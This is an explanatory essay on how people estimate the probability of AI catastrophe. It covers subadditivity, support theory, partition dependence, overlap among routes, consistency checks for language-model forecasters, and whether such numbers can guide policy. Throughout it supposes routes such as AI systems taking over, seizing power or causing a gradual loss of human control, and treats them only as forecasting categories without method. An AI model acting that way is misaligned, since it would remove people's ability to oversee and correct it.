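Another such market, *If AGI turns out to be a disaster, what will be the main cause?*, pays out only on the "primary cause", which a consensus of authoritative sources is supposed to identify. Its options include a lack of global coordination, weak safety protocols and runaway self-improvement. All three could describe the same disaster, in which competing countries skip safety work and one of their systems improves itself beyond anyone's control. The market's prices therefore depend partly on which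 cause traders expect those sources to identify.

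## Does splitting a risk into routes raise people's estimates?

Adding up the routes can give too high a total even when the routes don't overlap. In one experiment, participants put the chance that a death in the United States is due to natural causes at 58%. Other participants estimated the parts separately, giving 18% to cancer, 22% to heart attacks and 33% to all other natural causes. These categories don't overlap and cover every natural death, yet the estimates add up to 73%.

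Psychologists call this pattern *subadditivity*: people judge a whole to be less likely than its parts added together. Someone who divides "AI catastrophe" into routes that don't overlap could therefore still arrive at a higher total than if they had judged it as a whole. Exclusion clauses don't prevent this, because they only remove overlap.

### What people leave out of "all other problems"

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, asked people why a car might fail to start. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), a later account of the experiment, says that one group of college students saw a diagram with six kinds of fault and a seventh category, "all other problems". The students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures each category caused. Two other groups saw the diagram with three of the six faults removed. The researchers told every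 group that the named faults probably didn't cover all the possibilities.

| Category | Full diagram (93 people) | First short diagram (29 people) | Second short diagram (26 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | removed |
| Starting system | 19.5% | removed | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | removed |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | removed | 34.3% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | removed |
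| Mischief | 5.1% | removed | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
| Correct figure for "all other" | | 46.8% | 61.1% |

The last row adds the full-diagram group's estimates for the removed faults to its estimate for "all other problems". Both groups with short diagrams put far too little probability on "all other problems" and gave most of the probability of the removed faults to the faults they could see.

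Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience made the same mistake. With the first short diagram, they put 21.5% under "all other problems" when the figure should have been 44.1%. Slovic and colleagues judged them almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. But the mechanics' figure for "all other" rose by about 41% of what it should have, compared with 16% for students who saw the same diagram. The groups of mechanics were small (13 and 16 people), but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that people who knew more about a subject were less biased, though they still didn't adjust enough. If AI researchers share this bias, the 20% that the median respondent gave to "other" scenarios in the 2020 survey may be too low.

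That survey asked only for shares of a fixed total, but a list can also affect people's estimate of the total. Slovic and colleagues report that in a second car study, people who saw a short diagram judged a car less likely to fail to start, for any reason, than people who saw the full diagram did.

*Fault Trees* reports that adding detail to a diagram changed people's perceptions only slightly, but presenting one branch as two made that branch seem more important. Splitting "takeover" into sudden and gradual takeover might therefore raise its estimated probability more than adding examples under a single heading would.

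### Support theory

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed an explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). They argued that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Each description $A$ has a *support*, $s(A)$, which is the strength of the evidence for it in the judge's mind. If either $A$ or $B$ must be true, but not both, the judged probability of $A$ is

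$$P(A, B) = \frac{s(A)}{s(A) + s(B)}.$$

Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, state the theory's other main assumption. If a general description $H$ consists of two exclusive parts, $H_1$ and $H_2$, then

$$s(H) \le s(H_1 \text{ or } H_2) \le s(H_1) + s(H_2).$$

For example, "homicide" has no more support than "homicide by an acquaintance or homicide by a stranger", and that phrase has no more support than its two parts combined when people judge them separately.

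Suppose exactly one of four outcomes must occur, and the evidence for each is equally strong. The correct probability of each is 25%. But someone judging the first outcome compares it with a vague alternative, "not the first". If they give that alternative only half the combined support of the three outcomes it contains, their judged probability for the first is 1/(1 + 0.5 × 3), or 40%. Judging all four this way gives a total of 160%.

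Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a 67-year-old heart attack patient to 52 expert physicians and asked each to estimate the probability of one of four outcomes. The average answers were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for leaving hospital but dying within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living longer than that. Exactly one of these must happen, so the probabilities should add up to 100%, but the averages add up to 164%.

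When medical students read the same case, half of them put the patient's chance of surviving the hospital stay at 78% on average, and the other half put his chance of dying at 21%. Those add up to 99%, so the physicians weren't simply exaggerating whatever they were asked about. Support theory predicts both the physicians' result and the students', because the error arises when people compare one named outcome with several unnamed ones.

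Metaculus asks about each cause of a global catastrophe in a separate question that doesn't name the other causes. Questions of this form produce subadditivity, which could account for some of the 132% total, along with overlap between the causes and differences in who answered.

Koehler and colleagues also found that the total of people's probabilities depends on the evidence. They asked 115 people at Stanford to judge a student's main subject from one course the student had taken. There were four possible subjects, all social sciences. Only seven participants gave probabilities that totalled 100% or less. The totals were higher for courses related to all four subjects, such as statistics, than for courses only weakly related to any of them, such as French literature. AI forecasts might show the same effect. Someone who learns that AI systems have become more capable may find takeover, misuse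 and war all more plausible, and raise their estimate of each one's share of AI catastrophes, even though the shares can't total more than 100%.

### A pull towards equal shares

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, identify another bias, *partition dependence*, in which people's probabilities lean towards an equal split among whatever categories they are offered. They suggest that people start by giving every category the same probability and then adjust too little. Even leading experts in decision analysis showed the bias.

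Prava, Clemen and colleagues (2016), in *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys*, model a stated probability as a mixture of what the expert believes and several sources of bias. Keeping only the pull towards equal shares, a simple version is

$$\text{stated probability} = (1 - w)\,p + \frac{w}{n},$$

where $p$ is the probability the person would give without the bias, $n$ is the number of categories, and $w$ is the strength of the pull.

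Imagine someone who believes that 200 of the 1,000 futures end in catastrophe, and set $w$ at 0.2 (an invented figure). The answer then depends on how the question is divided:

| Categories offered | Stated chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Catastrophe, or no catastrophe | 26% |
| Four exclusive routes to catastrophe, or no catastrophe | 32% |
| Catastrophe, or four exclusive ways of avoiding it | 20% |
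| Four yes-or-no questions, each assuming that the earlier routes did not happen | 46% |

Listing more dangers raises people's estimates of the risk of catastrophe, and listing more ways of avoiding it lowers them. In the first three rows the stated probabilities still add up to 100%, so checking the total wouldn't expose the bias.

The last row adds only the new futures. Each question has two possible answers, so each small probability shifts towards 50%, and the errors add up. This shift may be much weaker in practice than the example assumes. Still, anyone using this method should compare the result with a direct estimate of the whole.

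The prospect of losing money doesn't necessarily remove the bias. The Journalist's Resource describes a 2013 study, *How Psychological Framing Affects Economic Market Prices in the Lab and Field*, that looked for partition dependence in prediction markets. In its first experiment, 192 people bet on financial, sporting and weather events. As the title indicates, framing affected market prices too.

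### How to tell subadditivity from overlap

A survey could separate the two effects by assigning people at random to three groups:

- The first group gives the chance of any AI catastrophe by 2100.
- The second answers the same question, but its wording names the routes: "from takeover, misuse, war, erosion or anything else involving AI".
- The third gives a separate probability for each route and for "anything else", with exclusion clauses.

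Suppose the three groups' average answers are 14%, 17% and 22%, where the last figure is the sum of the parts. If the third group applied the exclusion clauses correctly, overlap can't explain the differences. Naming the routes raised the average by three percentage points, and judging them separately raised it by another five. The survey should compare means, because the medians of the parts needn't sum to the median of the total.

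Using separate groups also avoids what Prava and colleagues call carryover, in which people's answers to earlier questions influence their later ones. Someone who has just given 14% for the whole might adjust the parts to match.

If the routes do overlap, researchers can ask a forecaster for four probabilities: $A$, $B$, at least one of them, and both. By inclusion-exclusion, the first two should have the same sum as the last two. Suppose someone gives takeover 10%, misuse 6%, at least one of them 12%, and both 1%. Takeover and misuse add up to 16%, four percentage points more than the figure for "at least one". Overlap accounts for one of those points, and inconsistent judgements account for the other three.

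*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) includes this test, called "AndOr", in a benchmark for language models that make forecasts. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) includes a simpler test, negation, which checks that the chances of an event happening and not happening add up to 100%. The medical results suggest that a forecaster could pass the negation test and still overestimate every part of a longer list, since the two-way split added up to 99% and the four-way split to 164%. The AndOr test is therefore more useful for lists of routes to AI catastrophe.

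Researchers can put each question to a language model in a fresh session, so that its earlier answers don't affect later ones. But a model that passes the test may still be inaccurate. Answers of 40%, 30%, 60% and 10% to the four questions are consistent, and so are 4%, 3%, 6% and 1%, which are ten times lower.

### Questions about existential risk

The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament asked participants to estimate both individual catastrophic risks and the total risk of catastrophe. Superforecasters' medians for the listed risks added up to 7.98%, less than the 9.05% they gave for the total. Subadditivity would push the sum above the total, so these figures show no sign of it. But the effect could be hidden, because the total also covers risks that weren't on the list and the same people answered both kinds of question.

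The Forecasting Research Institute also tested how the format of a question affects the answer. In a survey of 912 college graduates, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%. A follow-up survey gave people examples of low-probability events and asked for odds instead of percentages, and the median fell to about 1 in 15 million. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, thought the tournament's participants were probably less affected, because most of the experts already had views on the risks and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities.

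This experiment changed the format without splitting the risk, but the format affects the total when someone adds many small estimates. A person reluctant to write anything below 1% will give ten remote routes a total of at least 10%, even if they think the combined risk is much lower. Asking for odds would make it easier to give a lower figure.

### When the higher figure may be better

Splitting a risk can also remind people of real dangers they had overlooked. If so, their estimate for the whole was too low, and the sum of the parts may be more accurate. Slovic and colleagues describe a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama that damaged all five emergency cooling systems because the cables controlling them weren't kept apart. A safety analyst who had considered such a fire separately would have given a higher and probably more accurate estimate of the danger.

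Experiments provide evidence that forgetting affects people's estimates. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994) tested three explanations for why people underestimate the "all other" category. It identified biased availability, the tendency to judge by whatever comes to mind most easily, as a broad threat to likelihood estimates. Ambiguity about which category a cause belonged to could make the problem worse.

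But forgetting can't explain the heart attack results. The four outcomes were just different lengths of survival, so there was no unfamiliar possibility to forget. Every group's average estimate was higher than the frequencies in the medical literature, so in this case the higher estimates were clearly less accurate.

Another case from Redelmeier and colleagues is harder to judge. They asked 59 hospital doctors about a young woman with abdominal pain. Doctors who saw only two diagnoses put the probability of "none of the above" at 50%. Those who saw three more diagnoses gave those three and "none of the above" a combined 69%. The longer list may have reminded doctors of illnesses they had missed, or it may only have made them more prominent. Without knowing how often such patients have each illness, we can't tell which group was more accurate.

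The same uncertainty applies to most sums of AI risks. If mutually exclusive shares of the same catastrophes add up to more than 100%, at least one must be too high. But if someone puts the whole risk at 14% and its mutually exclusive parts at a total of 22%, either figure could be wrong, and there are no past AI catastrophes to check them against. Vivid scenarios may have inflated the higher figure. Slovic and colleagues warn that discussing an unlikely hazard can make it seem riskier regardless of the evidence, and cite the alarm that followed scientists' warnings about genetic engineering in the 1970s.

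Researchers could test why a list of routes might raise people's estimates by first asking them which routes they had already considered. If only people who had missed a route raised their estimates, the list probably gave them useful information. If people who had already considered every route raised theirs just as much, the more likely explanation would be that the list made the routes more prominent in their minds.

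Redelmeier and colleagues recommend breaking broad categories into parts and comparing possibilities at a similar level of detail. They add that spelling out the alternatives to a favoured answer may reduce overconfidence. For AI, that would mean describing the ways catastrophe could be avoided as specifically as the routes to it.

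## How much does overlap weaken the case that many routes make catastrophe likely?

A critic might accept that AI could cause a catastrophe through takeover, misuse, war or erosion, but deny that the length of this list is evidence that the risk is high. All four routes may depend on AI becoming far more powerful, safeguards failing and governments responding badly. If so, the four descriptions apply to largely the same futures, and adding a fifth or a tenth description might not cover any new ones.

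*AI doom is not only disjunctive* adds that anyone can split any event into as many "or" parts as they like, so the number of parts doesn't show how likely the event is. Takeover can be split into seven routes by the day of the week on which it begins, but this doesn't make it more likely. The same is true of "and" parts. An event that needs ten conditions still has a chance of about 90% if each condition has a 99% chance given the earlier ones.

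The post's author estimates a 5.25% chance that the first AGI project ends in doom, and about 25% across all projects. If projects were independent and equally risky, six would bring the total risk above 25%, and fifty would bring it above 90%. The author expects a very large number of AGIs, but also expects their outcomes to be highly correlated and the risk from each to fall with practice. The number of projects is therefore little help in estimating the total risk without also estimating how correlated the outcomes are and how quickly the risk falls.

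The researcher Nate Soares, writing as So8res (2022), defends the opposite view in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, where he puts the chance of ruin in our lifetimes above 90%. He lists things that must go right for humanity to survive, so each failure is a route to ruin. He accepts that the failures are correlated, mainly through humanity's general competence. He also accepts that a longer list can't push the chance of survival below the chance that he has misjudged this competence.

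Suppose humanity must meet five requirements to survive, and each has an even chance of being met. If the requirements are independent, the chance of survival is about 3%. If all five depend entirely on whether humanity is competent, the chance is 50%. Soares remains pessimistic because he thinks competence is unlikely, so his argument depends mostly on that judgement and not on the number of requirements.

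Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer the critic more directly by saying that their five risks rest on different assumptions. A preventive war, for instance, could break out before anyone has built the system it was meant to stop. These differences make it harder to argue that all the routes lead to catastrophe in the same futures, although routes with different assumptions can still overlap.

### How much the other routes add

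In the 1,000 futures, takeover is the largest route, at 10%. The other three appear to add 15 percentage points. How much they really add depends on the overlap:

| Relation between the routes | Points the other three add | Total |
|---|---|---|
| No future has two labels | 15 | 25% |
| All four are independent | 12.8 | 22.8% |
| Main example | 10 | 20% |
| The other three lie wholly inside takeover | 0 | 10% |

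In the main example, overlap removes a third of what the other routes seemed to add to the probability of catastrophe. The total is still twice the probability of takeover, the largest route, so someone who considered only takeover would miss half of the total.

The last row is the critic's extreme case, in which three more routes add nothing. To defend it, the critic has to claim that catastrophic misuse, war and erosion never happen without a misaligned takeover in the same future. That's a strong claim, because automated warning systems could start a war without any system seeking power. Showing that the routes share a cause isn't enough to support it, because the arms race in the earlier example quadrupled the risks of takeover and war but barely increased their overlap.

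A shared requirement is more useful to the critic, because it limits the total for every route that depends on it. Cappelen and colleagues consider someone who thinks there is at most an 80% chance that a technical barrier or a ban stops AI from becoming extremely powerful. If the figure is exactly 80%, the combined probability of all the routes that need such AI can't exceed 20%, however many there are. But a limit of 20% isn't very reassuring. To keep the risk below 5%, the same person must also think there is more than a 75% chance that alignment or oversight would save humanity if such AI were built.

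Routes can also overlap because they make each other worse, as on Kasirzadeh's accumulative path. Barak outlines such a case in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*. Job losses turn the public against AI, and terrorists use it in an attack that is serious but not catastrophic. The US government panics and restricts new models to the laboratories and national security. China starts its own secret programme, and eventually one side believes it has a temporary lead and is tempted to strike first. None of the early steps is a catastrophe, but without them the last step might never happen. Anyone who estimated the probability of each route as if the others were absent would underestimate the chance of this future.

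### Must exclusive routes each be small?

Exclusion clauses remove the overlap but lead to a different objection. If no future fits two routes, the probabilities of the routes and of "no catastrophe" must add up to 100%. This may seem to imply that each route must be unlikely, and that catastrophe as a whole must be too.

The probabilities of mutually exclusive routes can't add up to more than 100%. Ten such routes therefore have an average probability of at most 10%, and no more than one of them can be above 50%. But one could still be at 80% if the other nine added up to no more than 20%.

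The total probability of mutually exclusive routes depends on how likely each one is. Ten routes at 0.1% each add up to 1%, and ten at 6% each add up to 60%. A sceptic who dismisses each of ten such routes as far-fetched, but gives each one 6%, has therefore accepted that one of them will probably happen.

Even an endless list of routes doesn't have to make catastrophe nearly certain. If the first route has a 5% chance and each later one has half the chance of the one before, the total never exceeds 10%.

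### Overlap compared with other errors

Other sources of error are often larger than overlap. Ord's margin of a factor of three either way, for example, is a ninefold range.

Forecasters disagree even more. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) discusses the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, in which the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, about an eighth of the experts'. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cites a study in which a "concerned" group gave 25% and a group of "skeptics" gave 0.1%.

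| Source of error or disagreement | Ratio of the higher figure to the lower |
|---|---|
| Overlap in the main example | 1.25 |
| Greatest possible overlap among four routes | 4 |
| Median AI expert and median superforecaster | 8 |
| Ord's stated range, from lowest to highest | 9 |
| Concerned group and sceptics | 250 |

Even a small doubt about each step can matter more than overlap. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a "hesitant pessimist" who gives each of their four survival stories between a 5% and a 25% chance, if the earlier ones have failed. The resulting risk of doom is anywhere from 32% to 81%. (They give the lower figure as 24%, but 0.75 multiplied by itself four times is about 32%.)

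Routes missing from the list push the total the other way. The simple sum in the main example is too high by 50 futures, so it would be too low if unlisted routes ended in catastrophe in more than 50 others. Sienicki and Sienicki identify one way to miss such futures. Let $C$ be a specified AI catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, and $E$ an existential outcome, meaning extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment. Then

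$$P(E) = P(E \cap C) + P(E \cap \text{not } C).$$

The second term covers futures such as a gradual and permanent loss of control without a catastrophe. Suppose $C$ has a 20% chance and a quarter of such catastrophes end in $E$, which gives a 5% chance of $E$ through catastrophe. If gradual loss of control adds 3 percentage points, the total is 8%, and leaving out the second term understates the risk by more than a third. Sienicki and Sienicki say that nobody should drop this term without explicitly assuming that it is zero.

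Dung argues that concrete scenarios are probably easier to judge than general premises, and that considering more of them makes an estimate more precise. This is the best reason for making a long list. Using conditional probabilities prevents a new scenario from being counted twice, although splitting a danger into parts may still inflate people's estimates.

### Are the numbers good enough for policy?

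If estimates differ by a factor of 250, correcting one of them from 25% to 20% may seem pointless. Narayanan and Kapoor go further and argue that governments shouldn't base policy on such probabilities at all. They consider three ways in which a forecaster might justify a number to a sceptic:

- Past cases. A car insurer can use the records of similar drivers, but nothing resembling extinction through AI has ever happened.
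- Theory. Scientists can extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to rare large ones, but nobody has a comparable model of technical progress and governance.
- Personal judgement. Without either of the others, Narayanan and Kapoor regard this as guesswork.

A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't rule out inflated estimates for unlikely routes. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take something like a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that this forecaster is worse. The same 1% minimum would inflate a sum over many unlikely routes, and no realistic track record would reveal the error.

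They conclude that governments should choose policies that help across a range of possible risks, even if the risk turns out to be negligible, and should reject restrictions on AI development. They think a democratic government must justify a policy to the people it burdens, on grounds those people could reasonably accept.

Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that probabilities are useful even for unusual events. Hickman, a product manager at Metaculus writing in a personal capacity, argues that they are clearer than words such as "negligible" and that changes in them are informative. For example, Metaculus's forecast of a Russian invasion of Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, and the invasion began on 24 February. Narayanan and Kapoor don't reject all forecasts of unusual events, though, and this is a good reply only to people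 who do. Unlike a forecast of human extinction, which nobody will ever score, the Ukraine forecast could be checked within months.

A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay made the stronger objection that if the forecasts are too unreliable to justify restrictions, they are also too unreliable to show that restrictions are unnecessary, and that governments should also want policies that help if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want to limit people's freedom, but that principle doesn't establish how large the risk is.

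The rules for combining probabilities apply even to guesses. Someone who guesses that the probability of an AI takeover is 10% can't consistently put the total probability of AI catastrophe at 5%.

### Belief, plausibility and ignorance

Lohn agrees that a single probability is a poor way to express what people know about AI catastrophe, but he recommends asking for more numbers, not fewer. He gives the example of a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. Judging by those three, you might put the probability of rolling a star at 1/3. What Lohn calls your *Belief* in a star is 1/6, because only one side definitely has a star, and its *Plausibility* is 4/6, because as many as four sides could have one. The two figures differ because you don't know what is on the other three sides.

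For AI, Lohn proposes three numbers that add up to one: certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. Belief is the first number, and Plausibility is one minus the second. The probability is the first divided by the sum of the first two. A 25% probability could therefore come from 0.25, 0.75 and 0, if someone claims to know everything relevant, or from 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996, if they claim to know almost nothing.

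It's even possible that the sceptics and the concerned group have the same Belief in catastrophe:

| Group | Certain it will happen | Certain it won't | Ignorance | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.1% |
| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 25% |

With these invented figures, the groups agree about the evidence for catastrophe and disagree about the evidence against it. Lohn doesn't claim that the groups meant this, and he thinks their stated reasons point to different Beliefs. To find out, policymakers would also have to ask how strong the evidence for catastrophe is and how strong the evidence against it is.

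Unlike probabilities, Plausibilities can add up to more than 100% even when the outcomes can't both occur. On Lohn's die, the Plausibility of a star is 4/6 and the Plausibility of no star is 5/6, which add up to 150%. If forecasters answer a question about probability with something closer to Plausibility, their figures for different routes can add up to more than 100% even if the routes don't overlap.

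Evidence can be double-counted too. Lohn combines the estimates of two experts who are 4.5% and 6% certain of a catastrophe, with 70% ignorance each. If their evidence is independent, a standard rule gives a combined Belief of 7.8%. If both have read the same articles, that rule would count the articles twice. For this case he recommends a method closer to averaging, which gives 5.2%.

Lohn acknowledges that different rules for combining experts' judgments can give varied and sometimes strange results, and that Belief and Plausibility are still attempts to "quantify the unknowable". His method represents ignorance explicitly, but it doesn't show how much two routes overlap.

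### Which conclusions depend on overlap

Suppose a government will act only if the total probability of catastrophe is above some threshold. In the main example, the four separate figures limit the total to between 10% and 25%. If the threshold is 5%, the probability of takeover alone exceeds it, so overlap makes no difference. If the threshold is 30%, even the simple sum is too low. Overlap matters only for a threshold between the two limits. If the threshold is 22%, the government would act if it used the simple sum but not if it used the true total.

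Overlap affects comparisons between routes more, because the figure for misuse doubles if it includes the futures shared with takeover. Another commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that policymakers need to know what a proposed measure would change, which they can't learn from an overall probability of doom. In the main example, ending misuse could prevent 60 catastrophes or only 30, and the total of 200 doesn't show which.

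Some measures are worth taking whichever figure is right. Barak recommends early detection of new viruses and faster vaccine development, which would also help against natural pandemics. Other measures reduce one risk and increase another. Restricting advanced models to governments and trusted companies might prevent some misuse, but Barak worries that it would also concentrate power in a few hands. A government judging such a restriction needs to estimate separately how much it would change each risk, and how likely both harms are to occur together.
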